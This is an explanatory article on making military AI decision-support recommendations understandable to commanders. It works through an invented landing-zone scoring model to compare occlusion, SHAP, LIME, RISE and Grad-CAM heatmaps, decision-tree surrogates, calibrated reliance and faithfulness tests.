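# Explaining AI recommendations to military commanders: feature-importance heatmaps and decision-tree surrogates

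## Military recommendations and two levels of explanation

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action to a commander, who must accept, change or reject the recommendation. It may recommend a target, a route, a resupply schedule or a helicopter landing site. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from examples. Those rules are often too numerous and tangled for anyone to read. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of such software understandable to users.

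Two kinds of explanation can accompany a recommendation. A heatmap uses colour to show which inputs drove a single output. A small decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer, can approximate how the whole model behaves. An officer may become more confident in the system than is justified by the evidence if they take a good heatmap as evidence of how the system generally decides, or a good tree as the reason for today's recommendation.

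### What the systems recommend, and to whom

Commanders used computed advice long before machine learning. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematical models that estimate a weapon's lethality, forecast the weather or project the course of a campaign. It also cites research which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still received them as an aid to thinking. Headquarters have therefore long had to judge advice of unmeasured quality, and machine learning makes this harder because the reasoning behind its advice is harder to inspect than a set of equations.

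Probasco and colleagues define decision support as software whose output a person uses to make a decision, which excludes physical control such as guiding a missile in its last seconds of flight or steering a drone swarm. They sort its tasks into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning and execution (pairing targets with weapons, drafting candidate plans) and prediction (when equipment will fail, whether a plan will succeed), and they note that vendors' products often fall into more than one category. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines decision support more broadly in its 2026 study of uses beyond targeting, as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". The words "act upon" blur the boundary between decision support and physical control. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of explanation,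 since an explanation can only inform a decision that somebody still has to make.

The flagship American system is Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the policy institute CSIS. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. At US Central Command in 2024, it drew on 179 data sources. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every US combatant command was using it by March 2026. The Marine Corps opened it to all its units in October 2026. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes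 Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for uses including intelligence fusion, targeting and planning, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

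A third system, COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory, is still an experiment. It generates and compares courses of action, the Army's term for candidate plans. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin, California, in which leaders could convey their intent to the software by drawing on a shared map. The stated aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Thunderforge, for which the Pentagon awarded a prototype contract in 2025, has a similar purpose. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would bring AI-assisted planning to the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

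These products use several kinds of model, and a single recommendation can pass through more than one of them. In a Maven strike, as CSIS describes it, computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each. These models are image classifiers in a broad sense, because they assign a label, such as "vehicle", to part of a picture. An analyst reviews the label. A scoring model then proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike, and an operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models, which generate text, answer questions about the battlefield and help develop possible courses of action. Planning agents do more than a chatbot because they carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as assembling a plan and checking it against constraints. The question "Why did the system recommend this?" can therefore have different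 answers for the yellow box and the ranking. CSIS names the constraints that an operator can compare but not the weight that the ranking algorithm gives to each. An explanation of the ranking would have to supply those weights.

The people who receive the output also differ in what they need. An analyst checks a label against an image and can often see an error. A staff planner compares options and must defend one to a superior. A commander usually sees the recommendation last, after others have filtered it, and bears the responsibility for it. Before any recommendation is made, commanders also decide whether their unit should use the system at all. A separate CSET report on commanders' use of AI recommends that they set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such a system.

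Speed makes all of this more pressing. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of more than one every 90 seconds across the whole force. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as one with more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. The exercises support the claim about speed and headcount, but they are weaker support for the claim about judgement because CSIS doesn't report how many wrong recommendations the smaller cell caught or missed.

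### "Why this recommendation?" and "How does it usually decide?"

An instance-level explanation, which much of the literature calls a local explanation, describes why the model gave one particular output, such as a single recommendation. A model-level explanation, or global explanation, describes how the model behaves over all its inputs.

Both kinds of explanation commonly use features, which are the model's inputs, such as ground slope, distance or a patch of an image. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output, and a heatmap shows attributions as colours over an image, map or table. An explanation of the whole model may be a list of the weights that each feature carries in general, or a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to imitate the outputs of a complex one. The decision trees in later sections are surrogates.

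*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that almost all the studies it covered included some form of local explanation, on the reasoning that users need one to accept or reject a recommendation. The form varied: some studies listed each feature's contribution, while others showed the underlying data or a counterfactual (evidence against the recommendation). The widespread use of local explanations reflects what designers believe users need, and only experiments can show whether these explanations improve users' decisions.

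Model-level explanations have had less attention, though they bear directly on the commander's earlier decision about when to use a system. Probasco and colleagues describe a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An officer deciding whether to use such a model in a new theatre wants to know what it generally responds to, and a heatmap of one Houston street shows little about that.

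The table sets the two questions side by side for the four kinds of model.

| Kind of model | What the user receives | Why this recommendation? | How does it usually decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A label on part of an image | Which patches of this image led to "vehicle"? | Does it respond to shape, or to the road underneath? |
| Scoring model | A score or a ranking | Which features lifted this option above the others? | Which features matter most across all options? |
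| Planning agent | A plan with several steps | Why does this plan cross the river in the north? | Does it tend to prefer short routes to safe ones? |
| Language model | Text | Which documents shaped this answer? | Which sources or phrasings sway it in general? |

A second distinction is independent of the first. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) separates transparent models from techniques that generate explanations for black-box models, whose workings are hidden from the user. Anyone who has a transparent model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, can follow the computation from input to output, and so can answer both questions without further help. A large neural network needs a separate procedure to produce an explanation afterward, and that explanation can be wrong about the network.

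A decision tree may be the model itself or a surrogate for it. If the system decides by running each case through the tree, the tree is the model, and reading it reveals the actual rule. If the system decides with a neural network and an engineer has fitted a tree to imitate it, the tree is a surrogate, and its output can differ from the network's on the case before the commander. The two kinds of tree may look identical on the screen, so the display should state which one it shows.

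Language models readily write reasons for their own answers, and these reasons have the form of instance-level explanations. However, CSET lists fabricated justifications from language models as a risk, and a fluent paragraph may have little to do with the computation that led to the recommendation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and heatmaps and surrogates have to meet the same standard.

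### A landing zone with three features

The example that follows is invented, and so are its numbers. A planner needs a place to land helicopters, and a decision-support system scores the candidates from three yes-or-no features: whether the slope is gentle (G), whether the zone is near the objective (N) and whether it is clear of the reported threat (C). Each feature counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

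Score = 20 + 10G + 20N + 10C + 30NC

and the system recommends any zone that scores 60 or more. The last term is a bonus of 30 points that a zone earns only if it is both near the objective and clear of the threat, since the product NC is 0 whenever either is missing. Three yes-or-no features allow eight possible zones:

| Gentle slope (G) | Near objective (N) | Clear of threat (C) | Score | Recommended |
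|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | no |
| yes | no | no | 30 | no |
| no | yes | no | 40 | no |
| no | no | yes | 30 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 40 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 80 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 90 | yes |

The zone in question has all three features and scores 90. The zone with none of them scores 20 and serves as the reference input, the case against which a method computes attributions. The formula is readable, but the planner and the commander see only the score, so the system is as opaque to them as a neural network would be. The reader has the formula and can check any explanation of the score against it, which is rarely possible with a real system.

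An instance-level explanation accounts for the 70-point difference between this zone's score of 90 and the reference zone's score of 20. Slope contributes 10 points, and nearness and clearance contribute the other 60. Of those 60 points, 30 arise only because the zone has both, so any attribution method needs a rule for dividing those 30 between the two features.

At the model level, the table shows that the system recommends every zone that is near the objective and clear of the threat, and no others. A gentle slope always adds 10 points to the score, but slope does not change the recommendation in any of the eight cases. An accurate heatmap of the score will therefore show slope as a contributor, while an accurate decision tree of the recommendation can leave it out. Both are correct because they explain different outputs, but a commander who saw both might suspect that one was faulty.

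Real models have too many possible inputs to list completely in this way, which is why heatmaps and surrogates exist. Thirty yes-or-no features would give more than a billion combinations, and an image has far more than thirty inputs.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Whether an explanation helps a commander is a separate question from whether it accurately describes the model, and answering it requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the advice. Trust and reliance do not always match. A planner with ten minutes left may accept a landing zone from a system she distrusts, and a commander who trusts the system may still overrule it because he knows the valley.

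Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can fail through over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Suppose the enemy has moved since the threat report, so the landing zone is no longer clear. The system has applied its formula correctly and still shows 90, but with C at 0 the score would be 50, below the threshold. A commander who accepts the 90 has over-relied on the system, however reasonable the decision looked at the time.

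High trust is therefore a doubtful goal for an explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* says that one purpose of documents describing a model's training data and known biases is to increase overall trust in the model. But an explanation that makes people accept more good and bad advice alike raises trust and reliance without matching either to the quality of the advice. CSET warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, particularly under stress, and of organisations that rely too heavily on a system because it seems easy to use. People can also rely on a system too little. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November 2026, the American colonel who directs NATO's Maven task force complains of fellow officers who would rather stay with PowerPoint than use the new system. Whether their caution is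 a mistake depends on how often the system's advice is right.

Calibrated reliance is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of clicks, but to measure calibration they need to know which recommendations were right. In operations, they often never find out. If a commander rejects a landing zone, for example, no helicopter lands there and nobody learns whether it was safe. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance which of the recommendations they give participants will be correct.

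## Making a heatmap for one recommendation

The recommended landing zone scores 90 and the reference zone scores 20. A heatmap of the recommendation has to divide the 70-point difference among slope, nearness and clearance, then show each share as a colour. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM are five well-known methods for computing such shares, dating from 2013 to 2018. They can give different numbers for the same zone, so a planner who compares two heatmaps may mistake a difference between methods for a difference between zones.

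### From features to colours

With any method, an engineer chooses the features and then a reference input, changes the input or differentiates the output, computes the attributions, and draws them as a heatmap.

The features in an explanation can be coarser than the model's raw inputs. An image classifier takes in three colour values for every pixel, which are far too many to explain one by one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called super-pixels and treat each patch as present or absent. For text, they use words. The choice of features limits what a heatmap can show. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and no selection of patches can explain the label because the tone covers the whole picture.

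The heatmap depends just as much on the reference input. Suppose the planner compares her zone with one that is near the objective but steep and under threat. That zone scores 40, which leaves a difference of 50 points to explain. Slope accounts for 10 points and clearance for 40. Nearness gets none because both zones are near the objective, so it disappears from the heatmap even though the model and the planner's zone haven't changed. A display should therefore show the reference input next to the colours.

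There is no obvious way to remove part of an image. Engineers paint it black or grey, blur it, or fill it with the average of its surroundings, and each choice can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it creates fewer sharp edges.

The engineer also has to choose which output to explain. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods all work by removing features, and that three decisions define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the effect. In the landing-zone example, the engineer could explain the score or the yes-or-no recommendation. If she explains the recommendation, slope receives no credit, and nearness and clearance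 share all of it.

### Occlusion: removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. The engineer removes one feature, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

Attribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its reference value)

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's output for it. The method's name, occlusion, comes from work on images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a picture and watching the classifier's output to find out whether the model was locating the object or relying on the scene around it. If the output falls sharply, the covered patch matters. The method needs one run of the model for each position of the square. Petsiuk and colleagues, who used occlusion as a comparison, moved a square of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of 8, which takes about 440 runs on an image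 224 pixels wide.

Occlusion needs only three tests for the landing zone, one per feature. Removing only the gentle slope lowers the score from 90 to 80, so slope receives 10. Removing only nearness lowers it from 90 to 40, so nearness receives 50. Removing only clearance lowers it from 90 to 50, so clearance receives 40. The three attributions add up to 100, although the features together raised the score by only 70. Removing either nearness or clearance eliminates the whole 30-point bonus, so occlusion counts it twice.

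Removing features one at a time can also cause the opposite error, giving almost no credit to a group of correlated features that is important as a whole, as Covert and colleagues describe. Suppose a model treats a zone as clear if either of two patrol reports confirms it. If both do, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so each report receives an attribution of zero even though the score depends on having at least one of them.

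A commander who doubts the threat report can still use occlusion to get the exact score without clearance, which is 90 minus 40, or 50. The attributions are misleading only when someone reads them as shares of a total.

An engineer with access to the formula could differentiate it instead of removing features. If the three features could vary continuously, the slope of the score at this zone would be 10 for gentleness, 50 for nearness and 40 for clearance, the same values that occlusion gives. The two methods agree because the score is linear in each feature when the other two stay fixed. A neural network's output usually curves, so the effect of a tiny change in a feature can differ from the effect of removing it.

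### SHAP: dividing the joint effect

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. The features are the players and the model's score is the earnings. SHAP starts from the reference input, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. Since a feature's effect can depend on when it is added, SHAP repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

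| Order in which features are added | Slope | Nearness | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, nearness, clearance | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Slope, clearance, nearness | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Nearness, slope, clearance | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Nearness, clearance, slope | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Clearance, slope, nearness | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Clearance, nearness, slope | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 35 | 25 |

The 30-point bonus is credited to whichever of nearness and clearance comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 15 points on top of its own 20 or 10. The attributions are 10, 35 and 25, which add up to 70.

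The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

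Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical argument for it based on three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions plus the base value to equal the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

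The proof shows how to divide the credit if one accepts those properties, but not that a commander needs a division of credit. Clearance receives 25 points here. A commander who subtracts them from 90 gets 65, which is still above the threshold, but the score without clearance is 50. Anyone using Shapley values to judge what would happen if the threat report were wrong would therefore accept a zone that the system would reject.

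SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it also uses the model's average output as the base value, instead of the score of a single reference zone. When a feature is missing, SHAP averages the model's output over that feature's possible values. If the eight kinds of zone were equally common, the average score would be 47.5. The zone would then score 42.5 points above the base value, and the attributions would be 5 for slope, 21.25 for nearness and 16.25 for clearance. The ranking is the same as before, but each attribution is smaller.

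The averaging causes a problem when features are correlated. In a valley where almost every zone near the objective is within range of the threat, a calculation that treats the features as independent will score many zones that are near the objective but out of the threat's range, even though the valley has few such zones. Lundberg and Lee offer independence as an optional simplification. Covert and colleagues argue that only averaging over values that plausibly occur together follows the rules of probability, although this requires estimating how the features vary together, which is harder.

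Computing time is the other obstacle, because every added feature doubles the number of combinations to score. In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for any type of model, fits a straight-line formula to the sampled scores, as LIME does.

### LIME: fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random features, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

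It helps to begin with a plain version that gives every combination the same weight. Fitting a straight-line formula by least squares to all eight scores in the landing-zone table gives

Estimated score = 12.5 + 10G + 35N + 25C

The coefficients 10, 35 and 25 match the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 12.5 + 70 = 82.5 for the zone in question, which scores 90, and 12.5 for the reference zone, which scores 20. A linear formula can't reproduce a bonus that appears only when two features occur together, so the fit spreads the error across all eight zones.

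The match with Shapley values is partly a coincidence. Covert and colleagues note that an unweighted fit produces Banzhaf values, a rule from the theory of voting power. Banzhaf values average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, not over all orders as Shapley values do. The two rules agree when joint effects involve only pairs of features. If the 30-point bonus required all three features, Shapley values would give each feature 10 points of it, while Banzhaf values would give each 7.5 and leave 7.5 unassigned.

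Real LIME adds weights. It looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits how many features appear in the explanation. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original input grows, and the engineer sets the width σ. Copies that closely resemble the original thus count for more, and the formula fits best around the case that the commander is looking at.

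In the landing zone example, changing the weights changes both the feature scores and the prediction. If each removed feature halves a combination's weight, the zone itself has a weight of 1, zones missing one feature have one half, zones missing two have one quarter, and the reference zone has one eighth. Fitting all eight combinations with no complexity penalty then gives 10 for slope, 40 for nearness and 30 for clearance, and the formula predicts about 86.7 for the zone. If each removed feature instead cuts the weight to a quarter, the scores become 10, 44 and 34, and the prediction is 88.8.

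| Method | Slope | Nearness | Clearance | Sum | Predicted score for the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 | none |
| Shapley values | 10 | 35 | 25 | 70 | 90 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 10 | 35 | 25 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Linear fit, weight halves per removed feature | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 86.7 |
| Linear fit, weight quarters per removed feature | 10 | 44 | 34 | 88 | 88.8 |

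As the weights concentrate on the nearest combinations, the coefficients approach the occlusion values of 10, 50 and 40. Covert and colleagues prove that, in general, a linear fit that uses only the full input and the copies with one feature missing reproduces occlusion. Kernel SHAP uses different weights, which make the fit reproduce Shapley values exactly. They force the formula to match the model's output for the full input and for the reference, here 90 and 20, so any errors fall on the combinations in between. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the model's output. In the landing-zone example they add up to 80 or 88, while the difference between the two outputs is 70. In LIME's defense, it is meant to describe the model well near one case, and σ sets how near. But an operator rarely sees σ, and changing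 it changes the heatmap.

Two runs of LIME on the same recommendation can also produce different heatmaps, because LIME uses random sampling. An image with fifty super-pixels has too many combinations to score, so LIME scores only a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and identifies the sampling around the input as one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. Fixing the random numbers would make the heatmap repeatable but no more accurate, so running LIME several times and showing the spread is more honest, though it takes more computing.

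In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Faster hardware has cut these times, though the number of model runs per explanation stays the same. They also describe a more basic limit, which is that a straight-line formula may not be able to describe the model faithfully if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case in question. The software can measure how well its formula fits the sampled copies, and they suggest showing users that figure with the explanation.

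### RISE and Grad-CAM: heatmaps for images

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, also treats the model as a closed box, but it does without super-pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues cover the image with thousands of random masks, run the classifier on each masked copy, and give each pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible:

Importance of pixel p = [ 1 / (N × m) ] × Σ f(image × mask) × mask(p)

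Here N is the number of masks and m is the average mask value, roughly the share of the picture that stays visible. If the label "vehicle" scores highly whenever a certain patch is visible, that patch appears bright on the heatmap.

Masking each pixel independently would create speckled images that can confuse a classifier, and there would be an enormous number of possible masks. The researchers therefore start with a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one standard network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the single black sheep, so an analyst could see at once what went wrong.

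*RISE* acknowledges that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects in the picture differ in size, because even 8,000 masks are only a sample. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a more recent survey of explanations for object detectors, describes the maps as smooth and noise-free. The masks' soft edges do make the maps smooth, but the failure cases in *RISE* are reason to doubt that they are noise-free.

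Grad-CAM takes a different route, through the inside of the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces a set of grids, and each grid records where in the picture a certain learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids from the last such layer, where the patterns correspond to parts of objects and still have a position in the image. They then compute how much the score for a label would change if the values in each grid rose slightly:

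Weight of grid k = average over its cells of ∂(score for the label) / ∂(value of the cell)

Heatmap = the positive part of Σ (weight of grid k) × (grid k)

The method runs the network forward once and partly backward once, so it needs a tiny fraction of the computation that occlusion or RISE needs and suits live video much better. It has two drawbacks for military images. First, the map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, and a truck seen from orbit could fit inside one cell. Second, the method discards negative values to keep the map focused on evidence for the chosen label, so the map doesn't show an analyst what counted against "vehicle".

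### Choosing a method and drawing the map

The choice of heatmap method often depends on access to the model. A headquarters that buys a system from a contractor may receive only its outputs, which rules out Grad-CAM.

| Method | Needs the model's internals? | Images | Tables | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | No | Yes, covering patches | Yes, one column at a time | Yes, by grid square or by layer |
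| LIME | No | Yes, with super-pixels | Yes | Yes, by grid square or by layer |
| SHAP | No (Kernel SHAP) | Yes, with patches | Yes, the most natural use | Yes, usually by layer |
| RISE | No | Yes, its intended use | Poorly suited | Only if the model reads the map as a picture |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, gradients and a convolutional layer | Yes, in convolutional networks | No | Only if a convolutional network reads the map as a picture |

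SHAP also has faster versions for particular kinds of model. Deep SHAP, for instance, passes attributions backward through a neural network, so it needs access to the network's internals.

A model may take a map as input either as a picture or as a list of quantities derived from it, such as slope and distance to the objective. If the input is a picture, an engineer can remove one grid square at a time, but she has to decide what values to put in its place. Setting elevation to zero turns a hillside into land at sea level, which the model may rate as very good ground for helicopters. If the input is a list, the attributions belong to the quantities, and the display's designer decides whether to colour the hillside red for "slope". Some military displays colour a map by where an agent moved, and these contain no attributions.

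The colour scale can also distort an accurate set of numbers. When RISE is applied to all eight landing zones, it averages the scores of the zones that have each feature, which gives 52.5 for gentle slope, 65 for nearness and 60 for clearance. On a scale that starts at zero, the three would look almost equally hot. The zones without each feature average 42.5, 30 and 35. Subtracting these leaves differences of 10, 35 and 25, which show that slope has only a minor effect. RISE leaves out that subtraction, so its numbers rank the features but do not measure their effects. If the colours are also stretched separately for every recommendation, the brightest patch is always bright red, even where no patch had much effect. A fixed scale, with one colour for evidence in favour and another for evidence against, avoids this. Even a carefully drawn map can misrepresent the model, so heatmaps need separate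 tests of faithfulness.

### A chess position as a stand-in for a plan

Two demonstrations have brought these methods into military settings. In one, Govaers applied LIME to a neural network that evaluates chess positions, using chess as a stand-in for operational planning. The comparison is reasonable to a degree, because a chess evaluator reduces an arrangement of opposing pieces to one unexplained number, much as a planning tool might score a disposition of forces. Chess players can also use their own knowledge of the game to assess the explanation.

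Other work on chess shows how much depends on the choice of features. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* treats each piece as a feature and divides the engine's evaluation among the pieces. Removing a knight or a pawn works, but a position without a king is illegal, so its score is meaningless. A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME to avoid this problem by moving a piece to another square as well as taking it off the board. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the best existing techniques. Military plans pose a similar problem because a plan with no headquarters or no fuel is unworkable, so an explanation that deletes either one measures how the model responds to an unrealistic input. Moving the fuel depot 20 kilometres would be a more sensible test.

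Chess also leaves out much of what makes planning hard. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) conclude in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the British defence laboratory Dstl, that abstract games such as chess and Go are not directly relevant to real wargames. A chess player moves one piece at a time and chooses from at most about a thousand moves. In Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations, a commercial wargame they examined, a player may give orders to as many as a thousand units at once, and the possible combinations exceed ten billion. Chess players also see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. Explaining chess moves therefore gives no practice at explaining a system's assumptions about an enemy it could not see, which an explanation of a real plan would have to cover.

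Govaers's demonstration therefore shows that LIME can run on a problem somewhat like planning, but not that its explanations help users. Showing that would require evidence that planners make better decisions with the explanations than without them.

### Aircraft in satellite images, and the case for concepts

The other demonstration comes from the defence contractor Raytheon. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues consider an analyst who must confirm or reject the targets that a recognition system picks out of satellite images. They used RarePlanes, an open collection of 253 satellite scenes in which people have marked 14,700 aircraft.

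Target-recognition software may be proprietary and changes often, so the team assumed that they could not look inside it. Instead, they adapted VGG-16, a standard image network, as a stand-in. They kept its first four groups of layers unchanged, retrained the fifth, and resized the last layers so that the network would count an aircraft's engines, from zero to four. Since they had full access to this network, they could apply Grad-CAM to it.

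Some of the resulting heatmaps look sensible, with the bright areas on the wings, tail and engines. The team also printed others in which the colours carry little information, spread over irrelevant ground, or sit at the edge of the picture, barely touching the aircraft or marking only one wing. The heatmaps for a similar network that counted tail fins had hardly any bright areas, and the researchers conclude that the network was probably not working correctly. They also trained a network to recognise an aircraft's role. The collection held very few military aircraft and the network performed poorly on them, so the researchers show results only for civil aircraft, which are less useful to a military analyst.

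The team planned to train the stand-in to imitate a closed system, which would have made it a surrogate, though a large one. In the prototype, however, they trained it on the human labels in RarePlanes. Two networks can learn to count engines from the same labels and rely on different parts of the picture. The heatmaps therefore show how the stand-in counts engines, and they are evidence about a deployed recogniser only as far as the two behave alike, which the team did not measure.

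Stramandinoli and colleagues use the prototype mainly to argue that pixels are the wrong unit of explanation. A bright patch on a wing shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to the engines under the wing, the wing's angle or its shadow on the tarmac. An analyst reasons in concepts such as "four engines" and "swept wings", which she can check against what she knows of aircraft types. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) makes a similar argument from philosophy. He argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, and that different people need explanations built from different elements. An engineer may want the network's parameters, while someone who acts on its output may be better served by an explanation in terms of objects, colours or people.

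Several methods are designed to give explanations in these terms. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from hand-picked examples of a concept, such as pictures of swept wings. It finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then measures how strongly movement in that direction affects a label. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) needs no hand-picked examples. It cuts images into segments, groups the segments that the network represents in similar ways, and measures how much each group contributes to the label. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to share credit among concepts it finds automatically. StylEx generates altered versions of an image, changing one visual attribute at a time, and shows when the label changes.

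Stramandinoli and colleagues describe drawbacks to each method. TCAV is labour-intensive and can only find concepts that somebody thought of in advance, so the explanation misses any that the analyst overlooked. ACE and StylEx can find concepts that nobody anticipated, but people may not recognise them. The team proposes linking networks to stores of human knowledge, such as databases of objects and their relations, though it admits that an expert still has to select the relevant knowledge by hand.

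Studies of chess programs offer some evidence that concepts can be found inside a network. Earlier researchers had detected human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied the same method to openly available chess networks and obtained similar results. However, detecting a concept in a network does not show that it influenced a particular decision. A network may hold information about king safety without using it to choose a move, just as a target recogniser might register an aircraft's colour and give it no weight.

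The landing-zone example avoids this problem because its three features are already concepts that a planner uses. The same is true of many scoring models that work from tables. The case for concept-based methods is strongest for images, but even there it rests on argument rather than evidence from users. Stramandinoli and colleagues write that only experiments with human users can establish whether an explanation helps, and they suggest measures such as satisfaction, understanding and task performance. They ran no such experiment, so the Raytheon work, like Govaers's, does not show that users benefit.

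## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Analysts tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the areas they would have looked at themselves. This can mislead them, because a faithful heatmap of a poor model that relies on the edge of the picture will look absurd, while a method that hardly uses the model will produce an excellent-looking heatmap if it happens to colour the aircraft. Stramandinoli and colleagues suspected the network when they saw hardly any bright areas in their tail-fin heatmaps, but the pictures alone could not show whether the network or the heatmap method was at fault.

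Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a heatmap's appearance is weak evidence that it reflects the model. They compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, so it cannot explain one. Its output still looked strikingly similar to that of several heatmap methods and highlighted parts of the image that a viewer could easily take for the reason behind the label. On a satellite image of an aircraft, an edge detector would also outline the wings and engines.

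Engineers therefore use other checks. They can delete features in order of rank, randomise the model, make small changes to the input, compare methods, and change the reference input.

### Deleting features in order of rank

If a heatmap ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked features first should make the model's score fall quickly. In the deletion test, an engineer removes the features one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the model's scores after each removal. A lower average means a better ranking. The insertion test starts from the reference input and adds the features in the same order, so a higher average is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to evaluate RISE.

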